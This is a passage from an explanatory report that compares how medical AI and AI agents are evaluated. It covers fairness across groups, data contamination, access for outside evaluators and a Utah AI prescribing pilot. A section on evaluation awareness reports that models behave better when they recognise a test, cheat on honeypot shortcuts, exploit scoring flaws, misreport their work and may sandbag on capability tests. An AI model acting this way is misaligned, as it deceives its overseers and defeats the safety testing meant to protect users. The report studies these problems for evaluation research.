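An error in retinal screening harms the patient the software examined, but an agent's error may harm someone other than its user. Testers therefore need to consider people who never use the agent, as well as several kinds of user.

| Group | How an agent could fail them | What a tester could do |
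|---|---|---|
| Speakers of other languages | It misunderstands an instruction, or drops a precaution it takes in English | Run the same tasks in each language |
| Speakers of a dialect | It misreads an ordinary local phrase | Reword the instructions and keep the task the same |
| People with disabilities | It asks for confirmation in a window that a screen reader cannot read | Recruit users who bring their own equipment |
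| Beginners | It carries out a mistaken instruction that an expert would not have given | Have beginners and experts write their own instructions |
| People in other countries | It reads 3/4 on an American invoice as 3 April instead of 4 March, and pays late | Use local documents and rules |
| People affected who are not users | It holds up payments to small suppliers | Record who bears the cost of each error |

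The invoice agent shows why the last row matters. To pass its preregistered test, it had to pay at least 398 of 409 sound invoices correctly. Suppose 40 of them come from small foreign suppliers, and the agent makes mistakes on 4 of these and on 4 of the other 369. It pays 401 correctly and passes, although its error rate is 10% for the small suppliers and about 1% for the rest. The confidence interval for the small suppliers runs from about 4% to 23%, so the company would need to test more of their invoices to know how bad the problem is. The clerks who use the agent might never notice the problem, because the delayed payments affect the suppliers.

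Testers of agents have one advantage over medical researchers, who cannot examine the same patient as a White person and then as a Black person. They can give an agent the same task in two languages. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks in English and in Swahili, with these results:

| | Succeeds in Swahili | Fails in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in English | 165 | 15 |
| Fails in English | 5 | 15 |

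The success rates are 90% in English and 85% in Swahili. With two separate sets of 200 tasks, this gap would not be significant (z = 1.5). A paired test uses only the 20 tasks with different outcomes, which gives a z of (15 − 5) ÷ √20, or 2.2. A paired test with a few hundred tasks can therefore detect a gap that would require nearly 700 patients with the disease in each group of a retinal trial.

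If a translation makes an instruction vaguer, the agent will appear worse at that language than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by writing half of the tasks in each language first and translating in both directions. They cannot adapt tasks in a similar way for disability or expertise, because a model that imitates a beginner, for example, may not make a beginner's mistakes.

### Joint government tests in several languages

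Government institutes have begun testing models together across languages. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. The analysis, from November 2026, found no later exercise.

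*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the multilingual exercise, examines how well models' safeguards held up, how good their refusals were, and how reliable the evaluators were. It has chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes shared guidelines for translation and annotation, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Such guidelines are essential because different people grade each language. If the Korean graders are stricter than the French ones, the model will seem less safe in Korean even if it behaves the same in both languages. Having bilingual graders mark a shared set of answers in both languages would be a stronger check.

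The agent exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and a separate part covered cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people then annotated the results. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not treat the scores as their main result.

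Unlike the expert readers in the IDx-DR trial, the human annotators could consult the AI judges' verdicts, and they may have followed them in doubtful cases. This weakens any comparison between languages, because if the judges are less accurate in some languages, the annotators may miss the most errors in those languages. Future exercises should have people annotate at least a random sample without seeing the verdicts.

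### Unknown users, too many combinations and no agreed measure of harm

A trial can ask participants for their age and ethnicity, but the developer of an agent usually knows little about its users. The developer may be able to tell their language and country, but seldom whether they have a disability or understand the task. It could guess from their messages, but this would intrude somewhat on their privacy, and wrong guesses make real gaps look smaller. Suppose an agent fails for 5% of experts and 15% of beginners, and the two groups are the same size. If the developer labels 80% of each group correctly, the failure rates will appear to be 7% and 13%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Testing the agent with volunteers who describe themselves avoids the guessing, but volunteers may differ from ordinary users.

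The number of groups also grows quickly when testers combine traits. Ten languages, 20 countries, three levels of expertise, and users with or without a disability make 1,200 combinations. At 100 tasks each, a full test would take 120,000 runs. If the testers compared every combination with the average, about 60 would appear significantly different by chance alone. A developer can choose in advance a few groups where it has a specific reason to expect problems, and treat any other differences it finds as something to check in the next test. It can also use a multilevel model, which pulls the estimate for each small group towards the overall average. This prevents many false alarms, but it can make a small group with a real problem look closer to average than it is.

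Even with perfect data, testers would have to decide which differences between groups count as unfair. They can compare missed cases and false alarms for retinal software, but an agent might succeed equally often in two languages and still take twice as long, ask more questions, or refuse more legitimate requests in one of them. The same error can also harm some groups more than others. A late payment that a large company barely notices may leave a small one unable to pay its staff.

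Some definitions of fairness also conflict. Suppose an agent checks invoices from two countries with the same sensitivity and specificity as IDx-DR, 87.4% and 89.5%. If 10% of invoices from the first country and 20% from the second are faulty, then 48% of the invoices it holds from the first country will be faulty, compared with 68% from the second. A correct invoice is equally likely to be held in either country, but a held invoice is much more likely to be a false alarm in the first. Unless the agent makes no errors, it cannot equalise sensitivity, specificity and the share of held invoices that are faulty while the two countries have different rates of faulty invoices. The developer therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and should do so before seeing which choice makes its agent look fair.

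## Keeping the developer and the system from shaping the result

A company that has fixed its measures in advance can still influence the result during the test. It could adjust the software after a bad first month, exclude awkward cases as faulty, or tell the people who decide the right answers what its software found. The IDx-DR trial had safeguards against all three. A language model may also affect the result itself, by detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently.

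### Locking, escrow and masking

IDx handed control of its software to an outside firm, CCR, Inc., before the first patient enrolled. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, CCR locked the software, held the images and results in escrow, and denied IDx access to all three until the data were final. CCR also did the maintenance, because an engineer fixing a fault could look at results or change a setting.

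Another firm, Emmes, ran the trial from day to day as the contract research organisation, a company that manages studies for others. Emmes handled the data, monitored and audited the clinics, and found certified photographers near each one. The software sent its result for each patient directly to Emmes, which also received the reading centre's grades, so IDx could not compare the two and query the cases where they disagreed.

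Masking means keeping information from people it might influence. The readers, statisticians, reference photographers and clinic staff all worked without the software's results. If the photographers had known that the software had flagged a patient, they might have taken more care with that patient's reference pictures. The clinic staff learned only whether their own photographs were good enough. They might have started to look for sicker patients if they had seen a long run of negative results.

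### The company's remaining influence

These safeguards covered the months between the first enrolment and the final data. Before and after that, people with a financial interest made most of the decisions. IDx paid for the study, and all three authors who designed it had ties to the company. Michael Abràmoff was a director, employee and shareholder, James Folk was a shareholder, and Philip Lavin received fees for statistical advice. Lavin also devised the analysis plan, oversaw the database lock and analysed the data. The two authors without competing interests collected data at the clinics. All five signed confidentiality agreements with IDx.

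None of this shows that anyone distorted the result. The FDA commented on the design, the analysis plan is public, and Lavin could not see the software's outputs until the plan was final. But escrow does not control how a company describes its result afterwards. Abràmoff wrote the first draft of the paper, whose abstract overstates the sensitivity result as "superiority". Anyone who wants to check the analysis has to request the data from Abràmoff or Lavin.

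An analysis by a statistician with no ties to the company would have closed part of this gap at little cost. The rest is harder to close because someone has to pay for a trial, and the maker has the strongest reason to.

### Seven systems on the same photographs

Independent researchers can also test finished products. In 2021, the ophthalmologist Aaron Lee and colleagues published a comparison of seven retinal systems from five companies, including one that the FDA had authorised. They ran all seven on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US military veterans screened by hospitals in the Seattle and Atlanta areas between 2006 and 2018. In Retina Today, the researchers reported sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificities from 60.4% to 83.7%.

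The lowest figure looks alarming beside the 87% from the IDx-DR trial, but the two studies asked different questions.

| | IDx-DR trial | Veterans' study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults at primary care clinics with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Veterans using an existing screening service |
| Photographs | New ones, which staff retook if the software rejected them | Stored ones, which nobody could retake |
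| Disease to detect | More than mild retinopathy | Any retinopathy, however mild |
| Right answers | Expert grades of wider, stereo photographs | The screening service's original grades |

The third row probably matters most. A system designed to refer only patients with more than mild disease will clear those with mild disease, and the veterans' study counted each of those patients as a miss. Most of the systems had higher sensitivity when the researchers raised the threshold to moderate disease.

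The original grades also contained errors, so the researchers had experts regrade a random sample of 7,379 images without seeing the earlier grades. Against the new grades, the hospitals' human graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. One system came close on both measures (80.5% and 81.3%). Two others reached a sensitivity of 92.7% but raised more false alarms than the human graders. On readable images grouped by severity of disease, no system did better than the human graders, which suggests that part of those two systems' apparent lead in sensitivity came from flagging unreadable images.

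The most worrying result was that one system, with a sensitivity of 74.4% for serious disease, missed patients who most needed treatment. Retina Today gives this figure for severe retinopathy or worse, while University of Washington Ophthalmology's summary, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, places the shortfall in proliferative retinopathy.

The absolute figures do not carry over to the trials, but the systems can be fairly compared with each other because all seven processed the same photographs and were scored against the same answer key. Some of the 35-point spread in sensitivity may reflect different thresholds for referral. A clinic still could not have discovered the spread from the makers' own trials, because each trial had different patients. It also could not have used the finding to choose a product, because the University of Washington's summary labels the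 systems only A to G.

Retina Today describes an earlier comparison of three systems on 20,258 patients, in which one system marked every patient's pictures as either diseased or ungradable. Its sensitivity and false positive rate were therefore both 100%.

Independent comparisons are weaker when companies can decline to take part. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 makers to join their London study, and only 8 did. A maker that expects a poor score has a reason to stay away, so the eight may well be better than the market as a whole. A company that wants to sell an autonomous retinal system in the United States cannot decline FDA review.

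### Sealed tests and contaminated training data

A developer can also spoil a test by accident if test material gets into the data used to build the system, which is called contamination. Retina Today cites a meta-analysis which found that many retinal systems used the same datasets for training and for supposedly external validation. A system may then score well because it was trained on the same pictures, so the score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. The IDx-DR trial could not have this problem because CCR locked the software before anyone took the trial's photographs.

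Language models are much more exposed, because they learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. People post benchmark questions there, along with solutions and discussions of them. If a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, the model solves all of the leaked ones, and its true success rate on the others is *s*, then:

observed score = c + (1 − c) × s

If a model's true success rate is 60% and its training data include a fifth of the tasks, it scores 68%. A later model with the same ability, but with two fifths of the tasks in its training data, scores 76%, and the developer can report an eight-point improvement that does not exist.

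Searching the training data for the test's wording catches exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases. Testers can also write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests that the model trained on the original test, although the new tasks may be harder. If testers write the whole test after the developer has locked the model, the model can't have trained on it, just as the system in the trial couldn't have trained on the new photographs.

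When new tasks are too expensive to write for every model, an outside organisation can keep one set secret and report only the overall score. Running the test still means sending the tasks to the model, usually on the developer's own computers, so the organisation needs a contract or a technical barrier to stop the developer from keeping them. Each reported score also gives the developer some information about how to do well on the set. A developer that submits twenty versions and releases the best one has used the secret tasks to choose its product. The organisation should therefore limit the number of attempts and retire tasks regularly.

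Medical trials can have the same problem when their data are reused. In 2022, Digital Diagnostics tested a revised IDx-DR on the original trial's images, long after CCR's escrow had ended. The second test was weaker evidence than the first unless something else had kept those images from the people revising the software.

### Access for outside evaluators

In the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm controlled the software and kept the maker away from it. AI developers, by contrast, usually control the model themselves and decide how much of it outsiders may examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

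They find that testers often get little on all three. Many can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some evaluators get no access until a model is on sale. By then, its safeguards can hide its capabilities, and request limits may keep the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

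Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | What testers can do | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black box) | Send requests and read answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 (grey box) | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
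| 3 (white box) | Examine all internal computations and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The second level can make a test much more precise. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read answers will probably miss it in 1,000 runs. Seeing the probabilities would let the tester estimate the risk directly.

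An evaluator with more access could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods that other industries already use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does and reading rooms on the company's premises. That seems right, but these measures protect the company without making the evaluator independent of it. The company still chooses who tests its model and for how long, and it may edit the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2.

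A full escrow like IDx's is unlikely for the most capable models, because anyone who stole the files could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anything in them changes. An evaluator working inside the company could then confirm that customers are getting the model testers examined.

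Government testers often depend on the developer's cooperation too, and that cooperation can be limited. The British institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Officials have more power under the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, never specifies what this means in practice.

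### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants US law to require much of this for the most capable models. His outline has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail. Three of them concern testing:

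- A developer would have to assess the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or puts one to use internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or an outside organisation that it licenses, would test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or further training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
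- Evaluators would work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

The other two principles would slow development. One would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and in September the leading developers signed a White House accord that encourages others to do the same. VandeHei and Allen observe that the accord is voluntary and that no new law or real enforcement had followed by early December.

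David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that a large company can spread the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits over one family of models, while a business that adapts many small models for its customers would have to pay them repeatedly. Large developers would then face less competition.

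This objection would be serious against a broad rule, but it is weak against the one Amodei describes, which covers only frontier models, because few small companies train those. However, exempting smaller models leaves out the ones that some safety advocates worry about most, small models that anyone can download and alter. Medical regulation partly answers the concern about cost. IDx was a small company when it paid for its trial, and later makers could take the simpler 510(k) route, though they still had to run their own trials.

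Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, distrusts the source for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written about Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may well gain from rules that slow everyone down, which is a good reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the details, especially the threshold for a frontier model and the terms on which the government licenses testers. It is not a reason to reject mandatory outside testing, which would take decisions away from Anthropic as well as its rivals.

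### Systems that can recognise a test

The precautions so far guard against people with an interest in the result. A trial of a retinal system doesn't need to guard against the system itself. IDx-DR receives four photographs, and nothing in them indicates whether the patient is in a trial. If a clinic's patients, cameras and operators resemble those in the trial, the software should perform about as well in the clinic.

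That inference depends on the system treating a case the same way whether or not it is a test. With a language model, this may fail. The model receives instructions, files and messages, any of which may look artificial. An invented company may have suspiciously tidy accounts, or a temptation may be too convenient. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *r* of the runs:

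measured failure rate = r × failure rate when it recognises a test + (1 − r) × failure rate when it does not

If an agent fails in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the test runs, the measured failure rate is 2.8%. A larger test would not correct this error, and customers would still see a failure rate of 10%.

Results without failures are also weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. After 300 runs without a failure, the usual upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the agent recognised 270 of those runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30, which the tester can rarely identify, are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 10%.

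### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers or users). Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Both figures appear in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which cautions that this method gives only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

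Li and colleagues, whose team included researchers at the AI Security Institute, measured the ability directly by asking. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect records of tests and of real use. The collection has 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and includes both conversations and longer tasks with tools.
2. Show a model one record and ask a question with two possible answers, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance.
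3. Repeat with up to five questions, chosen for each model from a list of 20 because they worked best on a separate sample of records.
4. Calculate the share of answers that point to a test, which becomes the record's score.
5. Check how well the scores separate the tests from real use.

The last step uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful here because a question that mentions tests may raise a model's scores for every record. If all the scores rise equally, the records stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

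Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

| Developer | AUROC, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old, so current models can probably do better.

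Li and colleagues also found that the method can mislead. Every model they checked tended to rate records written by one of Anthropic's models as more like real use than records from OpenAI's or Google's. Which model wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, when it should have accounted for none. Using the same questions for every model lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. Rankings of models by awareness therefore need the same caution as rankings of retinal systems from separate trials.

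These scores measure what a model can do when asked, but not how often it considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or whether doing so changes its behavior. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### From recognition to changed behaviour

Developers can look inside their own models for more direct evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a search for internal signs that the model treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each record from an automated audit of behaviour, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete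 choice or action.

Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, all earlier models. The 43% comes from audits, which contain many contrived situations, so it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations. It also depends on a judge model, and such models make errors.

Cheema's article objects that the system card does not estimate which way awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is the most important missing estimate, because the audit would still be a good guide to the model's conduct if awareness only made it mention that a scenario looked artificial, but could be badly misleading if awareness turned harmful choices into harmless ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the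 company believes.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), tested the model with a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the model is not supposed to take. Some runs began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

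| Model | Took the shortcut, no statement | Took the shortcut, with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence cut the newer model's rate to about a fifth. The 34% may be too low, because the model could have suspected it was being tested in some of the runs without the statement.

The experiment took a couple of days and covered one honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. A sentence announcing a test is also far more obvious than the clues in a typical evaluation. But another of peralice's results supports the same conclusion. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task. It also misreported its work about as often as Opus 5.5. A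 developer that relied on the honeypots alone would have overestimated the improvement.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues mention that a model may behave badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

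### What more realistic tests can achieve

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use, but most benchmarks look very different from it. Three leading models classified records from a group of these benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average.

Even when a test's content is realistic, something about its form can let a model recognize it as a test. Li and colleagues included GDPval, a benchmark built from the work of real occupations, in their study. GPT-5.4 almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance when asked about the likely motive behind these tasks, but when asked where the same records came from, it pointed to a test in more than 89% of its answers.

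Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations, which start from genuine requests, and their models rarely treated the replays as tests. Li and colleagues found a limit to a similar technique. They removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the model under study write new ones, but the scores still showed traces of the model that wrote the original replies. This may matter little for OpenAI, which replays conversations with its own earlier models. The effect is probably larger for outside researchers who replay public conversations with another company's model.

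Testers can also measure how an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, instead of trying to eliminate that awareness. A company could give its invoice agent 500 invoices in a realistic copy of the accounts, and 500 similar ones with a statement that this is a test. If the agent mishandles 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.2), and the company knows that results from obvious tests are too favourable.

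If the two rates are the same, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. To tell which, the company would need separate evidence that the realistic version passed as real, for example from the questions that Li and colleagues used. A developer with access to the model's internal states can also vary the strength of the signals linked to test awareness and run the same test at each strength to estimate how much the score depends on them. Several research teams have strengthened or suppressed these signals and found that behaviour relevant to safety changed as a result.

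### Tests of maximum ability

Evaluation awareness undermines tests of conduct more than tests of ability. A test of conduct measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it takes a forbidden shortcut, while a test of ability measures the most it can do. A model cannot solve a hard problem just by recognizing that it is being tested.

| Kind of test | Result | How awareness could explain it |
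|---|---|---|
| Ability | Success | Only if the model used the knowledge to find or recall the answers |
| Ability | Failure | The model held back |
| Conduct | Good behaviour | The model behaved better than it would in use |
| Conduct | Bad behaviour | The model treated the situation as having no real consequences |

For a company that wants to advertise a high score in mathematics, a model's awareness of being tested is a minor worry compared with contamination. In a test for dangerous capabilities, failure is the reassuring result, but the table shows that it is also the less reliable one. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack may lack the ability, or it may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". Evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

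A developer should therefore assume that a model has a dangerous ability until the upper confidence bound on its score is below the threshold and there is also evidence that the model performed as well as it could. The developer can check this by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. A large jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. But this check requires access to retrain the model, and most outside evaluators can still only read its answers.

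## Moving from accuracy tests to supervised live use

The retinal pivotal trials measured the systems' accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether screening had saved anyone's sight. Screening can save a patient's sight only if the flagged patient sees a specialist, the specialist treats the disease, and the treatment works. Researchers can study these later steps only when a system is in real use, and by then its mistakes can hurt people.

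### Randomised trials of autonomous screening

Two later randomised trials of IDx-DR looked at practical benefits. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 to either an immediate examination with the software (81 people) or a referral with information about eye care (83 people). Within six months, everyone in the software group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Much of this gap comes from the trial's design, because the software group could be examined while they were already at the clinic. A more informative result is that 16 of the 25 participants flagged by the software (64%) went on to see an eye specialist.

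Of 100 people with more than mild retinopathy, software with the pivotal trial's sensitivity would flag 87, and about 56 would see a specialist if 64% of those flagged attended. With an ordinary referral, 22 of the 100 would. The software would therefore more than double the number who see a specialist, even though it misses some cases. This estimate is rough because the pivotal trial included nobody under 22, and because people with the disease may attend more or less often than others.

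Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) ran the other trial at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, where they randomised clinic days instead of patients. On 51 days, with 494 patients, the software examined people with diabetes first, and those it cleared could leave without seeing the specialist. On the other 54 days, with 499 patients, the clinic worked without the software. Specialists completed 1.59 visits an hour on the days with the software and 1.14 on the days without it, a gain of 40%. But each patient the software cleared counted as a completed visit, so wrongly clearing more people would have increased measured productivity.

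Neither trial measured whether screening preserved patients' sight. If 1% of patients lost vision within five years under ordinary referral, and autonomous screening halved that, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 patients in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can reasonably rely instead on older evidence that early treatment works, provided that somebody measures how many patients receive treatment.

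### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In January 2026, Utah began a live test of an AI system that takes a more direct part in treatment by renewing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including medicines for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also sells video visits with doctors. The state's AI office can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

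A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

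The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that patients pay a $4 fee.

Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
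| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Other accounts describe the phases differently. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed text sets a single limit of 250 patients for the whole list of drugs, which covers at least nine classes, so JD Supra's version would require about nine times as much review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so this may be a later change. If so, it removes 90% of the planned review when the system first acts alone.

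The Utah agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the system must reach before the next phase. State officials decide when the results are good enough, whereas IDx had to commit to pass marks before its trial. One of the phase one measures is the share of requests that the AI approves, which would rise if the AI wrongly approved more of them.

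### The first results and the agreement rate

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as the need for new lab work. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information in the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

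A higher agreement rate of 97% also appears in the state's data. Fierce Healthcare explains that whenever the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The agreement rate is therefore 91%. The 97% comes from rechecking only the disagreements, the same practice that inflates benchmark scores, and it could not have come out below 91%. (A third figure, 99.2%, appears in Doctronic's proposal. It comes from the company's own study of urgent care visits and has nothing to do with renewals.)

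Even the 91% covers only the cases in which the AI recommended renewal. For every 1,000 requests, the state's percentages work out like this:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the AI agreed in 848 cases, or 85%. The 258 requests that the first doctor thought needed a doctor's attention matter more for safety. The AI escalated 193 of them, or 75%, and would have renewed the rest. The figure rises to about 90% if the second doctor's opinion settles the disagreements, but nobody reviewed the 655 agreed renewals again. A doctor wanting more information also doesn't mean that a renewal would have done harm. Still, recognising 75% to 90% of the cases that need a doctor is less reassuring than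 a 91% rate of agreement with doctors.

The sample was small. If it had included all 250 patients, with one request each, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 86% to 94%. Many patients came back to renew a second or third drug, so the requests are not all independent.

The state's AI office welcomed the excess caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the new version is better at distinguishing the requests that need a doctor, it will also approve more of them.

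### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. Without such a check, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

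The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board's role is advisory. The response is persuasive about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the phases in which no doctor checks the renewal first.

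Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised more specific problems in March. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credited the pilot with real safeguards, including the review of the first 250 patients. But she said that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, that no independent evaluation was planned, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. She also pointed out that automatic renewal removes doctors' opportunity to use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up.

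The state has acted on much of this criticism. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the company's disclaimer of malpractice liability and lifting its cap on damages, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list, and adding screening questions and doctors' visits for three drugs that can cause serious bleeding. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun and that one drug has come off the list. Mello now advises the state.

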